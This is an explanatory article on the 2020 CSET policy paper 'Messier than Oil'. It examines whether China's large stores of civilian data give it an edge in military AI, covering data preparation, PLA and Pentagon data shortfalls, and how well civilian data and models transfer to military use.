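# "Messier than Oil": the 2020 CSET report on China's data and military AI

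## What did the report argue, and against whom?

*Messier than Oil: Assessing Data Advantage in Military AI* is a policy paper that Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn published in 2020 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It concerns an argument, common among American defence analysts at the time, that China will end up with better military AI because AI systems learn from data and China has more data than the United States. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn doubted that more data would lead to better military AI, though they did not deny that China has a great deal of it.

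CSET opened in January 2019, the year before the paper came out, within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its purpose was to give policymakers nonpartisan analysis of new technologies, according to the front matter of *National Power After AI* by Daniels and Chang (2021). Two of the paper's three authors, Chahal and Fedasiuk, also worked with Konaev and others on *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), which surveyed the Pentagon's own research on AI.

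### The claim that more data means better weapons

The best-known version of the data argument comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing and former head of Google's business in China. His book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, forecast that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade, according to *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018). Lee called data the new oil and wrote that "China is the new Saudi Arabia". *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) covered a speech that month in which he made the same comparison. The book sold well, and according to The Wire China, US senators read it before publication.

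Stanford Engineering recorded Lee's reasons for the slogan. By his count, the last big breakthrough in AI, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), was nine years old, and engineers everywhere now understood it. For most applications, a country no longer needed elite researchers, only competent young engineers. That made data China's biggest advantage, he argued, because China had the larger population and its people did far more of their buying and paying through their phones.

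These reasons concern commerce. It is easy to see why records of people shopping improve a shopping app. Extending that reasoning to weapons takes some extra steps.

The strongest version of the military argument goes roughly as follows. China has 1.4 billion people, and the state watches them closely. Privacy rules do little to limit what companies collect, and the government can access what they hold. More data generally makes a model more accurate. Civilian AI already recognises faces and steers cars, and many weapons need similar abilities. So a state that can use civilian data in military projects should field better AI-enabled weapons than a rival whose laws hinder this, and should field them sooner.

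Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) presents a version of this view as the conventional story among foreign policy experts. RAND's *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020), an October commentary, also treats it as conventional wisdom that elite researchers and fast computers used to keep America ahead, but that the lead now depends on data. The worry was still current in 2026, when RealClearWire's opinion piece *China’s Aspirations to Weaponize Data* (2026) warned that China systematically exploits biometric and commercial data for military ends. Its main example is a headband that athletes wear to train their concentration.

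### A score for China's lead

Scores also supported the claim. In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) scored China, the European Union and the United States in six categories worth a total of 100 points. The United States led overall, with 44.2 points to China's 32.3. China led on data, which carried 25 of the 100 points, with 11.6 to the United States' 8.1 and the EU's 5.4.

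For four of the eight data metrics, "Messier than Oil" divided the available points in proportion to each region's share of the total. For example, China had 525 million of the roughly 625 million mobile payment users in the three regions, so it received 2.5 of the metric's three points. The report lacked comparable figures for the other four metrics, so it ranked the regions and split the points 3:2:1. The EU received the points not shown in the table below.

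| Metric in Castro and colleagues | Points available | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadband subscriptions | 4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| People using mobile payments | 3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Data from internet-connected devices | 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Productivity data (organisations' own records) | 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Electronic health records | 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| High-resolution elevation maps | 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
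| Genetic data | 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Lightness of regulation | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total | 25 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

China leads on four metrics and the United States on the other four. China's overall lead depends heavily on broadband lines and phone payments. Without those two metrics, the United States leads by about half a point. The United States also leads, by 11.0 to 7.9, when the scores are adjusted for the size of each population or workforce. The results changed little when Castro and McLaughlin (2021) updated *Who Is Winning the AI Race*. China scored 11.6 and the United States 8.0, and the adjusted scores stayed the same.

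Castro and colleagues acknowledged that no straightforward metric exists for the amount and value of the data available in a country. They also thought China was wasting much of its data. Government agencies had neglected basic standards for collecting data, so computers could not read much of it, and companies had been slow to store their records in usable form. But better policy could fix those faults, so Castro and colleagues concluded that China's lead might grow. They also pointed to apps such as WeChat, through which one company can see a user's taxi rides, meals, hotel bookings and phone bills. In the United States, those records are split among several firms.

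The more serious problem for a question about weapons is that the eight metrics count a phone payment in Chengdu toward China's score but don't count a sonar recording of a submarine toward any country's.

### How a machine learns from data, and where oil misleads

Most of the systems in this dispute rely on machine learning. An engineer starts with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train it to recognise ships, the engineer gathers photographs and has people label each one with the type of ship it shows. The model predicts the type of ship in a photograph, and a program measures the error against the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error on that photograph. After many rounds, the model usually predicts well on new photographs, provided they resemble the ones used in training.

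More photographs help a model because they cover more of the variation it will have to handle, such as other angles, worse weather or a new coat of paint. A million labelled pictures of shoppers' faces would not help it recognise a frigate. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of a system for sorting patients by urgency. The system needs records from patients like those it will serve, and even records from a hospital elsewhere in the same country may make it worse. Accuracy also drops when conditions change after the data is collected. Engineers call such a gap between the training data and the data a model receives in use "distribution shift".

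Barrels of oil of the same grade are interchangeable, so a country can usefully add up its reserves. Payment records cannot stand in for radar returns, and their combined size in terabytes is of no use to an engineer. Burning oil also uses it up, so whoever holds a barrel keeps it from everyone else. A dataset can train any number of models and still be there afterwards, and a rival may hold a copy. Data does resemble oil in that it needs refining. Castro and McLaughlin put the gathering, cleaning and reshaping of data at 50 to 80 percent of the time a data science project takes.

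Others had attacked the comparison before Chahal and her co-authors. Samm Sacks, who worked on China's digital economy at the think tank New America, co-wrote a paper in June 2019 that called the analogy "seriously flawed". In the South China Morning Post article *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, she described China's data advantage as a myth that helped people argue against privacy law in the United States, and suggested that computing power, talent and the kind of data might matter just as much. The article also covered a study by the think tank MacroPolo that rated the two countries equal in quantity of data. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, made the point about interchangeability in remarks that CSET reproduced, saying that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

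Others had already questioned China's data advantage. "Messier than Oil" extended that doubt to military AI, where American concern was greatest and the Center for Data Innovation's metrics were least useful.

### The four assessments

Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn defined a data advantage as access to more data in a way that helps a country develop military AI systems. The second half of that definition does much of the work, since data that doesn't help doesn't count, however much of it there is. They then asked what having such an advantage means, whether commercial data matters for military AI, and whether big data will stay relevant. CSET's summary of the paper gives four key assessments, which in plain words are these:

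1. Nobody can settle which country has the advantage by finding out which one produces more raw data, meaning data as collected. Broad comparisons that ignore the particular application oversimplify.
2. For any one application, the advantage goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train a model, because that country can move faster towards a working system. The authors call this stage the experimentation phase.
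3. Commercial data has its uses but will matter less for operational military AI, the kind that works in military operations and not in the back office. China's access to it is unlikely to produce an operational advantage. Military applications need data from their own environments, and little ability exists to carry commercial data or models across.
4. Some newer methods might make large stores of real-world data less important, although it remains unclear how well those methods suit military needs.

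Some military writers still share the idea behind the experimentation phase. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) urge armed forces to compete across the whole process of collecting and processing data, building models and getting them into military systems, rather than racing only to deploy AI.

The assessments list labelling as a step but don't estimate its cost. This is a gap because labelling takes human labour, and labour costs differ between countries. In January 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said China's strength lay in rooms full of badly paid people marking pictures as tank or missile for ten to twelve hours a day, rather than in better algorithms, as C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI chief says data labeling is key to win race* (2023) reported. If Martell was right, the report's test could favour China in some applications because its labelling is cheaper,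 regardless of how much digital data its population generates.

### How much the authors claimed

The paper's assessments are more limited than a flat denial that China has a data advantage, and some are firmer than others.

"Messier than Oil" states without hedging that raw data volume is a poor measure. This is also the easiest part of its argument to defend, given how machine learning works and that even the Center for Data Innovation's scorers admitted the difficulty.

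"Messier than Oil" also makes a bolder claim, that commercial data is "unlikely" to give China an operational edge. The reason it gives is firmer, that "little ability exists" to transfer commercial data and models to military use. That reason describes the technology of 2020, and the conclusion would lose most of its support if civilian data or models turned out to transfer well. Commercial data could still help with logistics or office work under this claim, which also doesn't cover data that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gathers with its own sensors.

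None of the four assessments makes the boldest claim, that China has no data advantage in military AI. The authors could hardly have made it consistently, because if advantage exists only application by application, there is no national total on which China could be ahead or behind. China might lead in data for spotting ships in the South China Sea and trail in data for steering vehicles over rough ground. Consistent with this reading, the authors begin by accepting that the Chinese government "appears to have vast quantities of data" and ask what follows from it.

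### Three newsletters

The paper received only three documented notices in 2020, all in newsletters. CSET's round-up of its press coverage that summer mentions two of them. One was in *The Algorithm*, from *MIT Technology Review*, and the other was in the Tech Update of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Tech Update put the paper at the top of a list of notable reports, alongside another CSET project. The third notice appeared in The Batch, a weekly AI newsletter from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

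*The Algorithm*'s summary repeated, almost word for word, the report's claim that access to commercial data is unlikely to confer a military operational advantage. The sentence before it was less precise. It referred to the difficulty of assessing China's "military AI advantage", whereas "Messier than Oil" discussed a data advantage, which is only one ingredient of an advantage in military AI.

*The Batch* gave a fuller account and dropped more of the hedges. The paper said China had "potentially greater access" to commercial data, while the newsletter said China has the power to requisition it. Where the paper called data useful but less relevant, the newsletter called it "often useless" for military AI. It gave the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about a shell-pocked landscape from civilian traffic data. *The Batch* also reported that the paper concluded no country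 currently has a clear advantage in military AI, but the paper's four assessments do not reach that conclusion. A judgement about military AI as a whole would also have to weigh chips, researchers, budgets and the ability to get systems into service, because a country could trail on data and still lead on the rest.

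## What does it mean to have a data advantage in military AI?

Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn judged data advantage separately for each use of AI. Suppose two navies want software that recognises ships in photographs. The advantage goes to the first navy to reach the experimentation phase, when its ship data is ready and it can start training models and finding out which ones work. It has the advantage even if its rival owns far more photographs but is still preparing them.

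### From sensor to training set

Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disliked comparing data to oil. In a remark that War on the Rocks quoted, he said he treated data as mineral ore. Ore has to be mined and then needs a good deal of processing, and a military's work on data can stall at either stage.

A military must first collect data, and it can only record what its sensors can observe. A navy can photograph a rival's destroyers in peacetime, but it can't collect images of them fighting a future war, with decoys deployed and radars off. When a company builds or runs a system for the military, the military may also lack the contractual right to combine that system's data with data from elsewhere.

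The records then have to be digital and stored where a training program can access them. Old test reports may exist only on paper, and a patrol aircraft may save hours of video to a hard drive that never leaves the squadron.

Cleaning and transforming data means removing duplicates and corrupted files, converting units, and matching times so that a radar track lines up with a photograph of the same ship. The work is slow where each service bought its own systems with their own formats, and where every file has an owner who can refuse access. An article in War on the Rocks describes an analyst who needs 28 days to find, "beg for access to" and clean the data needed to answer a single question.

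Labelling data takes people who can identify what it shows. Almost anyone can mark a face in a photograph, but telling two classes of frigate apart through haze takes training, and if the photographs are secret, the labellers need security clearances. Some battle data can't be labelled reliably by anyone. For example, after a strike, nobody may know whether the burning vehicle was a missile launcher or a decoy.

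To optimise the data for training, an engineer balances it, so that it doesn't contain a thousand photographs of container ships for every one of a submarine, and sets some photographs aside for testing. An easy mistake is to test the model on frames from the same videos as the training photographs. It will then perform much worse at sea than its good laboratory scores suggest.

### Ten million photographs against a hundred thousand

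An example with invented numbers shows how the criterion works. Country A has 10 million unlabelled photographs of ships, and Country B has 100,000 labelled ones. At two minutes a photograph, labelling B's took about 3,300 hours of work, or roughly a month for 20 people. Labelling all of A's would take about 333,000 hours, or eight years for the same 20 people.

A has a hundred times as much data as B by raw count, but B has the advantage under the criterion in "Messier than Oil." That seems right, since B can start training a ship-recognition model today.

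But A doesn't have to label everything. It can hire 20 people to label 100,000 photographs and catch up with B in a month, plus the time needed to find and clean the files. After that, its larger store may start to help. If one class of ship appears once in every 100,000 photographs, B can expect to have one picture of it and A about a hundred. A can also run its first model over the unlabelled photographs, then label the ones it classifies with the lowest confidence. This method, called active learning, saves A most of the eight years it would take to label everything.

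So B has a head start, which could be short. "Messier than Oil" claims little more than this. CSET's summary says that the first country is placed to "move faster", but doesn't say that it would stay ahead. A's extra photographs might also be worthless. If a single camera took all 10 million of them over one harbour in good weather, B's smaller set could easily be better.

How much a month's lead matters depends on what B does with it. If B uses its model at sea, every patrol brings back new photographs, including some that the model got wrong. B can label those and retrain while A is still working through its first batch. But an opponent can make the first model obsolete. Goldman and Grossman describe how Ukraine in 2024 gave its drones software that kept them locked on a target after Russian jamming cut the radio link. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trailed fibre-optic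 cable, which jamming couldn't affect. In a contest like that, being able to repeat the preparation quickly matters more than having finished it first. According to CSET's summary of an op-ed by its own Katie Caroll, the ability to retrain models rapidly in a crisis may decide how well forces adapt.

### Other ways to measure it

MacroPolo's 2019 study had proposed a different measure. In it, Matt Sheehan compared data with labour. An economy depends on the quality, structure and mobility of its workforce as well as the number of workers. The study named five elements that make data valuable for AI, and it put the United States ahead on quality and diversity, according to the South China Morning Post.

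The experimentation phase doesn't directly measure diversity, so a navy could store, clean and label 100,000 pictures of the same harbour and count as ready. MacroPolo's measure would catch that problem, but it compared whole countries, a habit "Messier than Oil" argues against. The two ideas work better together. An analyst could first check whether the data for one application is ready, then how much of the real variation it covers.

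Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, prefer a broader term, "analytic superiority". It covers everything from collecting data to fielding models, as well as degrading or denying an adversary's ability to do the same. The experimentation phase ends where training begins, and Goldman and Grossman note that a project can still fail after that because the model never leaves the laboratory, doesn't fit the system that needs it, or has operators who get too little training. They would rather have a good-enough model in service than a better one still in development.

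Their definition also allows for an enemy who interferes. In the ship example, A could spend its month corrupting B's photographs instead of labelling its own. This is a more realistic picture of military competition but much harder to measure. Data is only one part of it, so a country could have analytic superiority with the poorer dataset.

### The PLA's data

Much of the public evidence on the PLA comes from Chinese journals. Fedasiuk's 2020 companion study for CSET drew on 58 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics had published since 2016. He identified limited access to data, a shortage of advanced chips, and a workforce short of security clearances and technical knowledge as the three main obstacles to the PLA's adoption of AI. But he also found that these writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections.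 They may have exaggerated the PLA's weaknesses too.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a later CSET study, reports more specific complaints. It examined 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others said the PLA tracks its data so poorly that its own organisations and its suppliers can't see what exists. Experts also worried that China lacked the combat data to train intelligent weapons, because it hadn't fought a war in more than four decades and its exercises fell short of the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some doubted that anyone could credibly label data from a battle, given the confusion and the enemy's attempts to deceive.

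These problems cover nearly every step of preparation, but Bresnick acknowledges that the evidence has limits. Only 20 of the 59 articles had authors affiliated with the PLA, and the other authors may have known little about its secret projects. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated recommendations for improvement as signs of present weakness. This could overstate the problems, though censorship could also lead the articles to understate them. None of the articles was published after 2022.

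The PLA has reorganised since then. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created an Information Support Force, which Xi Jinping called a key pillar of the military's network information system. In June 2025 it gave the new force its own engineering university, where future technical officers can study subjects including big data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, mentions both changes. Better networks and more data specialists should help the PLA store and share data, but they can't give it combat experience.

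Scarce, poorly integrated data was still a problem in the articles the RAND researchers reviewed, which date from January 2024 to July 2025. Underwater, sensors are limited and existing datasets are lacking. For complex air combat, there may be too few real examples to train on. The proposed remedies were to collect data from more kinds of operation, standardise measurements across systems, fill gaps with simulated data and design models that need less data. The RAND researchers acknowledge that journal articles may not match what the PLA does in practice. The articles are also weak evidence on whether the reorganisation is working, because the new force was barely a year old when the last of them appeared.

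Procurement records are evidence that doesn't depend on what officers choose to publish. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. According to CSET's summary of the study, the PLA wanted tools to generate, augment and combine data. It seems to know where its data falls short and to be spending money to fix the gaps, but the requests don't show whether the finished products worked.

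### The Pentagon's data

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon creates more than 22 terabytes of data a day, "far more" than the PLA, and wastes most of it. He said each part of the Pentagon had its own approach to data, and that pooling the data in one repository could give the United States an "insurmountable" advantage. But when a congressman asked about data that was ready for military AI, Wang called it "a jump ball", meaning that either side could still win it. In this testimony, which is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Wang distinguished raw data from prepared data, much as "Messier than Oil" had, and claimed a clear American lead only in raw data.

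The 22-terabyte figure turned out to be a mistake. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* traced it to an April 2017 meeting where Shanahan used it for the Air Force's intelligence and surveillance systems, such as U-2 imagery and radar data from the F-35. Scale AI confirmed that Wang had relied on an old article that wrongly applied it to the whole Pentagon. The true total in 2023 was probably much higher. Wang gave no figure for the PLA. He didn't show that it generates less data, though he may well have been right, since he based the claim on America's larger fleet of military hardware.

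Alexandr Wang also had a commercial interest. His company, Scale AI, organises and labels data, and Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that it was aggressively pitching its services to the Pentagon. In April 2025, Wang (2025) told another House committee that China was widening its lead on data and spending billions of dollars a year on data ready for AI. That testimony concerned AI in general, so it doesn't strictly contradict what he said in 2023, but both statements are reasons to buy more labelled data. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, testified beside Wang in 2023 and agreed that well-curated military data would make the key difference in tactical uses.

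There is better evidence for the waste than for the volume. The main source is *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024) by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that consulted almost 100 data leaders over 90 days. The board called access to data the central obstacle. It found that in some situations the Postal Service was still the fastest and most reliable way to move large amounts of data, and copying files onto hard drives or DVDs was the quickest way to combine data from different networks. Rules for classifying secrets were missing, full of errors or inconsistent with the department's own guidance. A naval architect told the board that most pre-1990s results from testing model ship hulls in towing tanks existed only on paper in inaccessible archives.

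The board also examined why this persisted. Contracts seldom rewarded companies for sharing data, and opening up their systems could cost them revenue. Staff who tried to share data met resistance from colleagues responsible for keeping systems secure. The Pentagon had been publishing strategies on the subject since 2003, and the board wrote that the Pentagon did not need more. There had been some progress, with the department's main analytics platform growing from 40,000 registered users to 111,000.

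On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War issued another Pentagon strategy, a memorandum on AI. Goldman and Grossman acknowledge that it covers access to data, along with computing and models, but they criticise it for concentrating on the most powerful models and for not setting out how to choose which uses matter most. They also call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation in specialised fields such as warfare.

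Paper records and systems that don't connect are problems for both militaries. They differ more clearly in collecting data, because American forces have fought far more recently. But combat data is specific to its setting too. Defense Daily reported that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, was in routine use by 2023, and that officials wanted to build on its work with Central Command, which covers the Middle East, to find the tanks, aircraft and missile launchers of more advanced opponents. Video of trucks on desert roads may not help much in finding those targets.

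China's lack of recent wars matters less for recognising ships, because American warships sail near its coast in peacetime and the PLA can photograph them. The Chinese writers in Bresnick's review worried instead about telling military vessels from civilian ones in crowded waters, which good labels would help with. But neither military publishes a count of its labelled ship photographs, so even for this one application an outsider can't tell which reached the experimentation phase first.

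## Does civilian data help a country build military AI?

Even if the PLA is short of labelled ship photographs, Chinese companies hold a huge store of payments, messages, faces and traffic records. Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn doubted that this store would do much for weapons. Their argument, as CSET's summary gives it, comes down to three premises, the second of which they leave unstated:

1. Military AI needs data from the environment it will work in.
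2. Commercial data comes from other environments.
3. Little ability exists to transfer commercial data, or models trained on it, to military applications.

"Messier than Oil" concluded that China's access to "commercial market data" is unlikely to give it an operational advantage. The unstated premise that commercial data doesn't transfer to military uses has held up less well since 2020 than the paper's other premises. It is true of phone payments, but not of everything that companies collect and sell.

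### The self-driving tank

The Batch's example of a self-driving tank shows how distribution shift supports the argument. A driverless car's model is trained on many miles of road, where the surface is usually smooth and grey with painted edges, and other vehicles mostly keep to their lanes. Shelled ground looks nothing like this. The same image can also mean something different in war. Freshly turned earth beside a road usually means roadworks, but on a track near the front it may mean a mine. More traffic data won't fix either problem, because it contains no craters and its labels mark turned earth as harmless.

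As an invented example, suppose a model judges the ground correctly 98 percent of the time on roads and 60 percent among craters, and the tank spends a fifth of its time on roads and the rest among craters. The model's overall accuracy is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 60, or 67.6 percent. If another million road videos raise its accuracy on roads to 99 percent, overall accuracy rises to 67.8 percent. If a few thousand labelled pictures of craters raise its accuracy among craters to 80 percent instead, overall accuracy rises to 83.6 percent.

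*The Batch* went too far when it wrote that the tank would get "no help" from civilian traffic data. A model has to detect edges, shapes and distances before it can assess a crater, and a network trained on traffic already does some of that. Engineers often start from such a network and retrain it on a smaller set of new pictures. The traffic data would save the tank's developers some work, but they would still have to collect pictures of craters.

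Some commercial data is also collected in the environments where militaries operate. *The Pentagon Is Transforming U.S. Commercial Satellites Into Tactical Battlefield Infrastructure* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a platform from the startup SkyFi that US Special Operations Command is reportedly testing. Special forces want recent imagery because vehicles move and targets disappear. A destroyer looks much the same in a company's satellite images as in a navy's, so distribution shift matters little here. But American firms sell much of this imagery, so it is a poor example of a Chinese advantage. It may also fall outside what "Messier than Oil" means by "commercial market data".

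### Personal data and intelligence

The conclusion of "Messier than Oil" covers only operational AI, and intelligence work is a borderline case. Lin (2026) told a congressional commission in April that the distinction between commercial and military data in China is often weaker in practice than in law. Lin listed phone metadata, logistics records, genomic data and consumers' locations among the civilian data that can become militarily significant once the PLA combines them with the intelligence it already holds.

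Datasets that may look harmless by themselves can reveal sensitive information when combined, which ISDP's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* calls an aggregation problem. For example, a delivery record shows where someone lives, but combined with phone locations and a list of employers, it might show which officers work at which base. Recorded Future's *Private Eyes* says the PLA and China's defence industry "almost certainly" exploit foreign social media and commercial data providers in this way.

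Personal data can also lead directly to an attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) described three Israeli systems used in Gaza (Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy) that depended on personally identifiable information. They called the systems' predictions error-prone and linked them to a large civilian death toll. Choosing whom to strike is an operational use by any ordinary definition, even if the systems do it badly, so a general claim that personal data is irrelevant to operational AI would be wrong.

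China's large population doesn't necessarily help the PLA, because the records have to be about the right people. Chinese intelligence can't locate an American pilot from payment records in Chengdu. It needs foreign records, which it has to buy, steal or collect from the open internet. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* mentions that Beijing recently published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese military officers. Beijing needed accurate records on those officers, which records on 1.4 billion people in China couldn't replace.

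Much intelligence work also consists of searching records with an already trained model. "Messier than Oil" defined a data advantage by its help in developing AI systems, so its conclusion could stand even if all of this is true. That defence is rather narrow, because a phone record used to aim a missile at a command post endangers the people inside whether or not it also helped train the model.

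### Pretraining and fine-tuning

General-purpose models are a more direct challenge to the argument, because developers train them on civilian data and then adapt them to other work.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors, as it does for a model that learns to recognise ships. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. The model also picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

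In fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples from one task, such as a few thousand intelligence reports paired with good summaries. The model keeps most of what it learned from civilian text and adjusts to the vocabulary and format of the reports. A military can then supply thousands of examples instead of the millions it might otherwise have needed.

Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn saw little ability to make this kind of transfer in 2020, but it was under way by 2024. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that commercial AI labs were working with states and militaries to fine-tune their models on military data. They also described a contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised software to automatically turn public information into targeting reports.

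Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker opposed the military use of civilian models, and part of their case supports the older argument. They argued that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they were trained on. They also quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who cited security weaknesses in not recommending commercial models for operational use. Their paper is good evidence that militaries were trying to transfer civilian models, but not that the results worked in combat.

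A Royal Australian Air Force learning page similarly states that general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements, so the Pentagon is supporting specialised ones. This is compatible with fine-tuning, which is needed because the general model isn't good enough by itself. But the military still has to provide some of its own data. GovCIO's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reported that Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, said the hardest part was adoption, which included giving AI access to the right material in the right secure setting.

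Pretraining on civilian data probably helps more when the military task closely resembles a civilian one. Officers write reports in the same languages as civilians, so translation, search and summarisation should transfer well. But web pages contain very little about how a particular submarine sounds through a layer of cold water, so the navy still needs recordings.

The PLA's requests fit this pattern. The PLA asked suppliers to deploy large language models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also asked for rapid translation of Ukrainian documents and for a language model that would gather information about people online so that the PLA could try to influence them. Recorded Future (2025) found that PLA media and researchers argued for using generative AI in intelligence work. It also warned that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the analysis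 less objective, which means that the limits of a model's civilian training can carry over into military use along with its abilities.

None of this clearly favours China. Developers have largely used up the open web, and public text now gives little competitive advantage, according to a paper on China's data policy from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. American developers could train on the same web. In February 2026 CSET's researchers still judged that China trailed the United States in the most advanced models and noted that the PLA was asking for models trained on American chips.

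The reason "Messier than Oil" gave for its conclusion has weakened, but the conclusion could still hold. Civilian data now reaches military systems through models that both China and the United States know how to build. China would gain an edge if its developers could train these models on useful private records that American developers had no equivalent for. Factory data, which China is trying to bring to market, could be one example. Payments and chat messages seem less promising for weapons.

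### From police cameras to shops

The best measurement of transfer concerns data that moved in the opposite direction, from the Chinese state to private companies. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether face-recognition firms with access to police video later produced more commercial software. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one. They measured output by counting the firms' new products in the state's software register.

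A government contract brings money, reputation and connections as well as data. To separate the effect of the data from the rest, the three economists compared firms that had all won police contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the police agency's prefecture had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared each firm's output before and after its first contract, allowing for fixed differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them.

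After three years, data-scarce contracts had added about 5.8 commercial products per firm and data-rich ones about 7.7. The estimated effect of the extra data is the difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of what the firms had produced before. Data-rich contracts also added 2.9 more government software products than data-scarce ones did, so the commercial gain didn't come from neglecting the police. Yang speculated in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that this was because a firm can apply the same algorithm in several places at once.

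The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, $35.3 million on average against $19.9 million, so they may have been better to begin with. But their output hadn't been growing faster before the contracts, and the estimate hardly changed when the economists controlled for age, funding and earlier production. The economists also never observed any data changing hands and used the number of cameras as a proxy, which is a harder weakness to remove. Their program for sorting products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

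If the result is sound, data and models can sometimes move between government and commercial use. But faces look much the same in the street as in a shop, so this was an easy case. A sonar model would be a much harder test. The study fits well with the advice in "Messier than Oil" to judge data one application at a time, and less well with the paper's general statement that little transfer is possible.

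The PLA application closest to civilian use is probably guarding bases, where civilian face recognition should need little adaptation. Its requests included cameras that recognise people in masks, storage for at least five million faces, and visitor terminals that could exchange information with the police's mobile network in real time.

That request also points to a gap in the argument. China has a lot of police video, which is neither commercial data nor data from a military environment. Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data. A comparison of company data alone could miss much of what the Chinese state can offer the PLA.

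### American companies' users abroad

James Ryseff, a RAND analyst, accepted in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) that the quality and labelling of data usually matter more than volume, but objected that "Messier than Oil" took a Chinese lead in commercial data for granted. He pointed out that Google and Facebook collect data across the Americas, Europe, Africa and most of Asia, while Baidu and WeChat had only a handful of users outside China. He argued that American companies therefore had more data, and of greater variety, and that models trained only on Chinese data would struggle abroad.

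This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the two countries by population. It is a less fair reply to "Messier than Oil", which refers to China's "potentially greater access" to commercial data and considers what would follow "even if" China had far more. The paper also discusses what data a government can use. Facebook's records of users in Brazil belong to Facebook, and the Pentagon can't simply take them. Ryseff also left out TikTok, whose Chinese owner already had a very large foreign audience in 2020.

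His point matters most for intelligence. He called data on people's social connections, employers and finances a "gold mine" for intelligence agencies, and for this purpose a global user base is worth more than a large domestic one, because the people of interest are mostly foreign. On weapons, his position was close to the view he was criticising. He wrote that the relevant data would come from soldiers, vehicles and exercises, and that no organisation would have more of it than the military itself. He proposed pooling it with allies. In 2020 the US Army could not easily combine data from its own tanks with data from Marine Corps tanks, let alone British ones.

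### What the PLA buys from civilians

The belief that China can use civilian data to build weapons comes largely from military-civil fusion, a policy meant to make civilian and military technology benefit each other. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. One aim is to let civilian companies compete for defence contracts. The policy creates legal ways to obtain civilian information and capabilities, but ISDP cautions that this doesn't mean data is transferred automatically.

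*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", the paper's term for companies that don't report being owned by the state. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Still, 11 of the 15 biggest winners were older defence suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

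The figures exclude secret contracts, some vendors probably have hidden links to the state, and McFaul and colleagues couldn't tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the pattern. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

Buying civilian technology is different from using civilian data. A young company that sells the PLA a vision system provides its engineers' skill and perhaps a model it pretrained on civilian pictures, but it may hand over no data. An award notice that names the winning company doesn't show what data the company trained its product on.

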